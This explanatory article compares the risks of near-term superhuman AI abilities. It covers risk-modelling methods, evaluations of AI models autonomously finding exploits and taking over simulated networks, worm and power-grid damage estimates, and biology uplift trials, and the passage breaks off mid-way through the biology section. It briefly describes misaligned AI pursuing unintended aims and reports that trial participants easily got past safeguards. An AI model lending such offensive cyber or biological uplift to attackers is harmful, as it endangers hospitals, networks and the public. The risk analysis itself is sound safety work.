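# Ranking Near-Term Superhuman AI Abilities by Risk: Hacking, Biology and Strategic Reasoning Compared

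## What does it mean to rank AI abilities by risk?

Ranking AI abilities by risk means ordering them by the harm each could lead to. Governments, AI companies and the people who defend hospitals, laboratories and computer networks all do some version of this because they can't guard against everything at once. Much of the published work concerns two abilities: hacking (breaking into computer systems) and biology, where the worry is that an AI system could help someone make and spread a dangerous disease. A third candidate is strategic reasoning, which means planning against opponents who are also making plans. The order has practical consequences because AI systems now rival the best specialists at hacking and parts of biology, and perhaps at strategy too.

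An *AI ability* is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities in much the same way, and includes how competently the system performs the task and under what conditions. *Superhuman* means better than the best human specialists at a stated task. The task has to be stated because a system can be superhuman at one task and unable to do any other, like the chess program that beat the world champion in the 1990s. *Near-term* covers abilities that AI systems of late 2026 already have, plus those that researchers widely expect within about five years.

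### From ability to harm

An AI ability causes harm only when someone with a motive uses it against a target with a weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". For example, an AI system that finds software flaws can help a programmer repair a product before release, or help an extortion gang lock a hospital's files and demand payment. Using the same system, the gang would get much less out of a hospital that keeps its software current and its backups offline.

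*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates *misuse*, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It also includes a third group, systemic effects such as mass unemployment, which nobody intends and no single system causes. The distinction between misuse and misalignment affects rankings because a misuse risk depends partly on how many people want the harm, whereas a misaligned AI system could cause harm that no person wants. Many more people want to steal than to kill millions, for example, but this difference limits only the risk of misuse.

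Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues use this definition in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), but also describe a fuller one from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A *risk model* supplies all three by describing step by step how an ability leads to harm and estimating how likely and how large the harm is. Touzet and colleagues stress that a score on a hacking or biology test is only an input to such a model.

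Analysts often summarize a risk model as a single number, *expected harm*, by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

expected harm = (probability 1 × harm 1) + (probability 2 × harm 2) + …

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk this way, over a given time period. The period matters because a 1% chance per year is roughly a 5% chance over five years.

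### Three yardsticks

The formula doesn't specify what counts as harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that AI risks include lost money, physical injury, eroded trust and violated rights, and that these may have no common unit. Three measures cover most of what people mean when they call one ability more dangerous than another.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would not be extinction, because about eight million people would still be alive. "Existential" risk in Grey and Segerie's scale is broader, and also includes permanent losses that people survive, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

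A *mass-casualty event* is one event that kills many people, but writers differ widely on how many. California's AI safety law sets the threshold at 50 deaths, while Grey and Segerie call an event "catastrophic" only if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A claim about catastrophic risk therefore means little without a stated threshold.

*Harm to individuals* counts everyone who suffers, whether they lose their life, money or privacy, and whether the harm comes from one large event or millions of small ones.

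An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose there are three AI abilities. Ability A has a 1% chance each year of killing 2 million people. Ability B is certain to cost 20 million people money and kill 100 people each year. Ability C has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people.

| Measure, per year | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Order, worst first |
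|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 20,000 | 100 | 80,000 | C, A, B |
| Chance of a million deaths or more | 1% | 0 | 0.001% | A, C, B |
| Expected number of people harmed | 20,000 | about 20 million | 80,000 | B, C, A |

Each ability comes first in one of the rankings, even though everyone here agrees on the facts. Someone who cares only about extinction would put C first and leave A and B tied at zero. Someone who asks what happens in a typical year would worry only about B, since A and C kill no one in most years.

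Each measure also has faults. Counting people harmed gives a stolen fifty dollars the same weight as a death. The result also depends on which harms are counted. The table counts only the dead for A, but if A's disaster also left two billion people ill or out of work, a 1% chance of it would equal B on this measure. Expected deaths depend on a probability that nobody can observe. If the true chance of C were 1 in 400,000, C would tie with A at 20,000 expected deaths, but at 1 in a million it would rank well below A. There is no record of past extinctions that could distinguish between these probabilities.

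The expected-deaths line also includes only people now alive. Grey and Segerie note that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe, and that some researchers therefore prioritize preventing one, even if it is unlikely. Others put present harms first. This disagreement is about values, so better forecasting will not settle it.

One way to compare risks without a common unit is to sort them into broad bands. Touzet and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which places pandemics and cyberattacks on the same grid of likelihood and impact bands. Such a grid gives less detail than exact scores, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that exact scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially in comparisons between different fields.

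### Total risk and added risk

The table attributes each risk entirely to AI, but some of the risk usually existed already. People stole money online and governments ran biological weapons programmes long before chatbots. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole amount absolute risk and the difference from some baseline marginal risk, or more plainly, total risk and added risk. If Ability A's disaster had a 0.8% yearly chance before AI, AI adds 0.2 percentage points, or 4,000 of the 20,000 expected deaths. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to store needs to know the total risk, while a company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much risk the release would add.

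Researchers try to measure part of that addition directly as *uplift*, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with the tools the person had before. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend experiments that compare people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. They calculate an uplift ratio by dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. If 5% of participants finish a task without AI and 20% finish it with AI, the ratio is 4. If some people finish with AI and nobody finishes without it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a signal for the closest scrutiny because the AI system has given people an ability they lacked.

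A ratio alone doesn't show how large a risk is. A rise in probability from one in a million to four in a million gives a ratio of 4, as does a rise from 5% to 20%, but the first may matter far less. The ratio is also hard to measure, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Experimenters use harmless stand-in tasks instead and have to hope that success at these predicts success at the real thing.

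The choice of baseline can mislead even when every measurement is sound. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use or proposed, including unaided human performance, AI models from an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. Suppose ten models come out in succession, and each raises the yearly chance of A's disaster by a tenth of a percentage point over the one before. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 2,000 expected deaths, but the total increase since before the first model is 20,000. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline already includes modern AI.

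The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A company can withdraw a model hosted on its own computers, but not files that others have already copied. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging each new open-weight release against the last one. The pre-AI baseline is also getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks carried out without AI will become difficult to identify as AI spreads into ordinary work, which would leave experiments with recruited participants as perhaps the only way to measure what AI adds.

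### From a test score to a risk figure

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI set out six steps for turning an AI system's test results into an estimate of harm. Their approach draws on nuclear engineering, where analysts since the 1970s have estimated the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures.

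The first step is to choose scenarios, since nobody can model hacking or biology whole. A scenario names an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For hacking alone, the categories that Murray and colleagues give as examples yield 560 combinations. They throw out the implausible ones and keep a few that past records show to be common, or where AI seems likely to help attackers most. In the second step they split each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate:

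yearly risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is analyzed in the most detail. If an attacker must complete several stages in turn, it is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If two independent routes lead to the same goal, with chances *p* and *q* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

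Third, the modellers estimate these quantities for attackers who use no AI, mostly from historical records, and ask a specialist to check them. (Murray and colleagues tested one specialist by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.) Fourth, they pick measurable signs of what an AI system can do, which in practice are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They want benchmarks that current systems have not mastered, because a test that every system passes is no use for comparing them.

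The fifth step estimates how benchmark performance translates into success in a real attack. The modellers show experts one benchmark task and ask them to imagine an AI system for which this is about the hardest task it can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts estimate the chance that a given criminal group with that system would get through a given stage of the attack. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence in that range, then revises these after discussion with the others. The modellers repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty to produce a curve from test score to probability. The estimated uplift is the gap between that curve and the probability without AI. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model simulate the experts.

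In the last step, a computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of outcomes gives probabilities, such as a 10% chance of more than a billion dollars of damage a year.

A made-up example shows why the modellers keep the quantities separate. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 15 each and the success rate to 15%, the expected loss rises to $270 million. The total nearly triples although no quantity grows by more than half, and a test that measured only success rates would miss most of the increase.

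Murray and colleagues developed and tested the method on hacking, and a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covers nine cyberattack scenarios. They believe the method should also work for biological weapons, with harm measured in deaths instead of dollars.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on judgement, especially where events are rarest. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can test those models against outcomes. Splitting a scenario into finer stages makes each question easier to answer, but it also limits the model to particular routes, and real attackers may find others. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues give routes outside the model a probability of zero. They also concede that their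 ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the method probably understates risks that consist mostly of rare, enormous events. They advise modelling those separately.

Ranking abilities by risk requires less precision from a model than estimating an exact figure. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can differ widely on yearly damage and still agree on which countermeasures are worth most, and the same could hold for the order of abilities. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or assumptions. The evidence is also better for some risks than for others. Criminals break into computers every day and leave records behind, while an estimate for extinction has no past cases to draw on. The evidence for biology is somewhere in between. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit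 on the risk, but that record is of little use for estimating the risk from attackers equipped with the AI systems of late 2026.

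## How well can AI hack, and how much damage could it do?

Hacking is easier to measure than dangerous biology, because testers can let an AI system attack a real program or a practice network and see whether it gets in. An attacker needs a *vulnerability*, a flaw that weakens a system's security, and then an exploit that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit take different skills. A full intrusion takes many such steps, from gaining initial access to reaching the machine that holds what the attacker wants. The most prized flaws are *zero-days*, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so can't have fixed.

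AI systems of late 2026 can do all of this without human help against some targets. Whether they do it better than the best human specialists depends on which part of the work it is and how well the target is defended.

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Some of the most detailed results on finding flaws and writing exploits come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular, a security company, ran the tests with OpenAI, the model's developer. It gave GPT-6 Astra and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges required finding a new flaw, and others required exploiting a known one in a realistic setting.

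| Difficulty, as Irregular predicted it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% solved | 63% solved |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. The browser result is weaker than it sounds, because Irregular had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to break. The model failed most Medium and Hard challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with every available protection in place. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so human specialists' judgements of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to which tasks AI can do.

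OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports more alarming evidence. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, the top rating for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A model qualifies if, with no human involved, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

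OpenAI first ran Astra on a standard test of writing exploits for known flaws, and it scored 100%. The company worried that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system.

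This is somewhat at odds with Irregular's finding. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have steered Astra towards promising targets. OpenAI says that Astra needs "the right tools and access". OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating the danger, since the Critical rating obliged it to delay parts of the release and restrict who could use the model's hacking skills. However, a reputation for powerful models also attracts customers.

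Neither company reports how human specialists would have done on the same targets. Hacking competitions allow a more direct comparison. In 2025 OpenAI's much older GPT-5 placed 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. But contest puzzles are small and always have a solution, while a professional looking for a flaw in a real product may spend months and find nothing.

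### Running a whole intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks hacking ability by the length of task that a model can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, and the model must succeed at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, the limit was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. Doubling every eight months means nearly threefold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means nearly sixfold.

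Two models released in spring 2026 then performed too well for AISI's tasks to measure their full ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight to twelve hours, on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text each model could process to keep scores below the maximum. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and other experts might have been faster or slower.

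Short tasks also test skills one at a time, so AISI built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. The later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model began with a foothold inside.

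AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research and follows many of the practices security experts recommend. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review it. Each earlier range contained a weak path planted for the model to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

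*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a specialist's time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

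Succeeding in all twelve runs is strong evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. All the runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how often the model would defeat others.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several features that made Zero Energy easier than a well-run real network. No security team was there to notice and remove the intruder. AISI had turned off one of the stronger Windows protections for technical reasons, the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most organisations have,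 though old equipment and careless users often give real attackers a way in. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and it thinks bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results further.

The absence of human defenders may matter most. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, scoring 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. But it was hardly any better at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%.

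On this evidence, AI systems carry out many intrusions faster and more cheaply than specialists, and the best of them find flaws in widely used products that professionals have missed. No published test shows them beating a top human team at the hardest targets or against alert defenders. AI intrusions outside the laboratory have been cruder so far. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of the AI models that accidentally reached real companies' systems during tests that summer also used basic means such as exposed passwords.

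### What a computer worm could cost

None of these tests gives a figure for harm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to estimate the harm from worms that destroy or lock data on large numbers of machines. They chose this kind of attack because two such worms in 2017 were plausibly the most costly cyberattacks ever.

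Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think that worst-case versions of either attack, with only modest changes to the code, could have cost on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry's makers had accidentally included an off switch, which halted it after seven hours. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and its makers tried to confine the damage there, but it still spread around the world.

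Between 1998 and 2005, individual amateur hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of computers. Security then improved, and the recent major attacks have come from governments. Amateurs now lack what Halstead and Righetti call an *elite exploit*, which works without the victim clicking on anything, lets the attacker run commands remotely, gives at least administrator-level control, and is effective against more than 10 million systems.

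The 2017 worms support the idea that elite exploits are the main obstacle to making a worm. The US National Security Agency had secretly developed such exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. Within two months, both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Once the exploits were available, the other tasks were evidently not very difficult. Most of the specialists and forecasters Halstead and Righetti surveyed agreed that elite exploits are much harder to make than anything else a worm needs, often by a factor of ten or more.

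Their risk model divides possible attackers into five classes: about a million hobbyists, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, 100 to 1,000 organised groups such as criminal gangs, 10 to 50 states on the level of Iran or North Korea, and about five leading states. For each class they estimate the chance that it is able to release such a worm in a given year, and the chance that at least one member would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives the class's yearly chance of attack, *p*. The expected damage from the first major worm is then:

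expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per worm

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Adding the five chances would double-count years in which two classes attack.

A made-up example shows how AI could change the expected damage. Suppose the yearly chance of releasing a worm is 5% for the leading states, 3% for the next tier, 1% for organised groups and zero for individual professionals. The chance of at least one worm in a year is then about 9%, and if a worm does $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is about $0.9 billion a year. If AI raises the chance to 10% for organised groups and 20% for individual professionals but leaves the states' chances unchanged, the chance of at least one worm rises to about 34% and the expected damage to about $3.4 billion a year, an increase of $2.5 billion.

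Halstead and Righetti based their estimate on a hypothetical study at the end of 2025, in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time for three months, could make an elite exploit with the help of AI. They assumed by default that the AI model was open-weight and had no safeguards. By their count, a quarter of individual professionals is 2,500 to 25,000 people, so some would probably want to cause havoc, even if the share was very small. In this scenario, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

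They consider only the first worm because its effect on later ones is hard to predict. It might frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators. As a check, they asked the respondents to judge the overall risk directly. In the scenario, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. That total is higher than the first figure partly because it includes later worms and the damage expected without better AI.

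The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 21 people answered the first round of the survey and 17 the second, which included just four cybersecurity specialists. Halstead and Righetti recruited the specialists largely by convenience, and everyone read a 16-page version of their argument, without their probabilities, before answering. They also supplied the figure for damage per worm, but respondents could and did disagree with them about who would attack, especially about how willing states are and how capable organised groups are. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

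The main formula also leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, although programmers can also use AI to find and fix flaws. The median respondents thought that safeguards, or a head start for defenders, would lower the risk. The model excludes worms that rewrite their own code after release, so its figures don't cover a worm that an AI system steers as it spreads. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a self-spreading AI worm in June 2026, but only on a simulated network, which can't show how far such a worm would spread among real machines with people defending them.

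The timing estimates have become outdated fastest. The median specialist expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. The respondents gave these dates before Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now call the dates conservative. They argue that AI hadn't met the bar when they wrote, because Anthropic had released no version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that an open-weight model of the same strength would meet it. The Astra results are evidence that AI is closer to the bar, but they don't settle whether AI has met it, because they measure what a model does by itself, while the scenario concerns what thousands of moderately skilled people could do with an unrestricted one. Irregular's unsolved "Elite" challenges don't settle this either, since "Elite" refers to the company's own difficulty scale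 and not to elite exploits in Halstead and Righetti's sense.

### Why blacking out a country is harder

A worm that needs one rare ingredient is a natural worry when AI starts to supply that ingredient. An attack on a power grid is different. Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which GovAI published in July 2026 alongside the worm study, estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week.

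The blackout has to be so large to cause $100 billion in losses. Spread over 100 million people and seven days, that is about $140 per person per day, more than half of US economic output per person. A smaller or shorter blackout could reach the same total only if each person lost even more a day.

Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The best-known one, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. An attacker could try to cause a larger blackout by physically damaging equipment that is hard to replace, or by starting a failure that spreads through the grid and then preventing engineers from restoring power. Van der Merwe found that the difficulty in both cases is combining many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets in one operation, rather than any single skill.

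As a result, a high score on any single AI test would reveal little about the risk to the grid, whereas for a worm, a developer can watch for one ability, making elite exploits. Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a bad trigger for costly precautions, since an AI system that let ordinary criminals carry it out would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. The leading states may already be capable of such an attack, but fear of retaliation deters them outside wartime, so it is unclear how much AI help would add to the risk from them. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier, and he suggests that they would be a more useful warning line.

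AI systems are becoming able to do the coordination themselves, which weakens this reassurance. Zero Energy required a model to plan for many hours, test its guesses and build its own tools, and the median run cost $168. Running a few hundred such attacks at once would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so money and staff would limit an attacker much less than they do now. However, power companies use specialised equipment that Zero Energy didn't include, and the attacks would still have to succeed at the same time while engineers fought back.

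### Nine kinds of attack compared

Worms and blackouts are rare. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers a wider range of attacks. Murray and colleagues applied their six-step method to nine scenarios, including extortion by an organised criminal group and disruption of infrastructure by attackers with a state's resources. They divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 broad tactics, such as gaining entry or stealing data. They then estimated how AI would change each quantity in their risk formula.

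In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 already raised the expected damage compared with having no AI. The expected damage rose significantly again when the researchers assumed an AI system that could reliably do every task in their two sets of test problems.

They found no single reason for the increase. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers or more attempts, and in others it raised the success rate or the damage per attack. Neither beginners nor experts consistently gained more from AI. The largest gains came in three of the 14 tactics: getting into a system, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage. With worms, by contrast, nearly everything depends on one skill. These findings suggest that a policy designed around elite exploits would not address much of the added risk from hacking.

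Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions because of how they obtained them. Nine human specialists estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had language models play the part of experts and one specialist check for implausible answers. Where both gave estimates, the language models came close to the humans on probabilities but often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also predicted a lower total risk, and this gap widened as the test tasks became harder. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low, especially for highly capable AI systems. The human specialists also disagreed most about the hardest tasks, so the estimates are least certain for the kind of AI system that now exists.

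### How many people do cyberattacks kill?

All of these models measure damage in money. Halstead and Righetti explicitly exclude health effects, and SaferAI reports yearly economic damage. Monetary estimates are enough to compare cyberattacks with each other, but comparing them with a disease requires a count of deaths.

A cyberattack usually kills indirectly, by stopping something that people need to survive. Hospitals are the clearest example. When criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, the staff may lose access to medical records, laboratory results and scanners, and ambulances may have to take patients further away. Nearby hospitals then have to treat more people than usual.

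It is hard to prove that a cyberattack caused a particular patient's death. In September 2020 an attack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, forced an ambulance to take a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but couldn't show that the delay had caused her death. A clearer case followed an attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for several London hospitals. In 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

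Statistical studies can detect deaths from hacking that no investigator could attribute individually. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Normally about 3 in 100 Medicare patients die during a hospital stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died. The paper estimates from this difference that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The true number for the United States must be higher, because the estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone who died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere.

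Not every study finds a rise in deaths. WannaCry hit dozens of British hospital organisations, and *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) compared the affected hospitals with others. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day, but the study found no increase in deaths. That may mean that staff coped well for a short time, or that there were too few extra deaths to distinguish from ordinary variation.

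Even the American death toll is small relative to the financial damage. It is close to California's threshold of 50 deaths, but that threshold applies to a single event, and these deaths came from many attacks over six years. WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage with no measurable increase in hospital deaths, so the financial damage a worm does is a poor guide to how many people it kills.

An attack on infrastructure could be far deadlier. No cyberattack has caused a blackout large enough to study, so the best guide is the accidental power failure that struck much of the north-eastern United States in August 2003. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths over two days in New York City, which had some 8 million people. Applying the same daily death rate to van der Merwe's scenario of a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people gives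 roughly 4,000 deaths.

That figure is crude and could easily be too low. New York's power returned before most emergency generators ran out of fuel, and in a week-long blackout water pumps, pharmacies and food deliveries would also begin to fail. Extreme cold or heat would add deaths among people who couldn't heat or cool their homes. But even ten times as many deaths, 40,000, would be well short of a million, and van der Merwe considers such an attack exceptionally hard to carry out.

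## How well can AI do dangerous biology, and how many people could it kill?

Researchers use written questions, computer exercises and laboratory work on harmless organisms to measure how well AI can do dangerous biology, and the results differ. AI systems have outscored most specialists on written virology questions since 2025, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, 2025 models gave beginners little measurable help.

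Neither result is enough to estimate a death toll, which also depends on how many people want to start an epidemic, how many of them the police would stop, and how far the disease would spread.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language. They can explain a published method or suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are narrower models trained on biological data. They predict or design molecules and even genomes, the complete genetic instructions of an organism. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Working out one shape in the laboratory used to take months or years.

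A general model could help more people do what experts can already do, while a design tool could help experts do something new. So far, design tools have been hard for non-specialists to use. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to interpret AlphaFold's entry for a half-remembered protein. But general models are learning to run specialist software themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), eight leading models used such software on practical problems in molecular biology and matched or beat human experts. Most design tools are also open source, so their makers can't withdraw them.

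### Better than most virologists on paper

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. The questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments, a skill scientists usually learn through practice. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the respondent has to pick out every true one. Ten statements allow 1,024 answers, so guessing rarely works.

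On a SecureBio test of hands-on knowledge, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialisms. That isn't quite superhuman, but it shocked the researchers who had designed the test. One of them, Jasper Götting, suggested to the publication Transformer that people call such knowledge "tacit" because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, though a language model can.

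A model's own test scores may not show how much it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some used several AI models and the internet, and others used only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 6.9.

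Four of the task sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. The comparison favors the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. Safeguards were a weak obstacle, as nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used to cause harm.

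### Beginners in the laboratory

Earlier trials had mostly tested whether AI helps people plan an attack on paper, though making a virus takes more than a good plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant uplift. By 2025, Anthropic's planning trial had found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, which contributed to the company's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards.

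*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Active Site, the research organisation behind the study, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work or told them which materials to use. Three of the five tasks represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one.

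Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). Participants struggled to get accurate, specific answers, and the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials. Beginners may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better than people who used it less.

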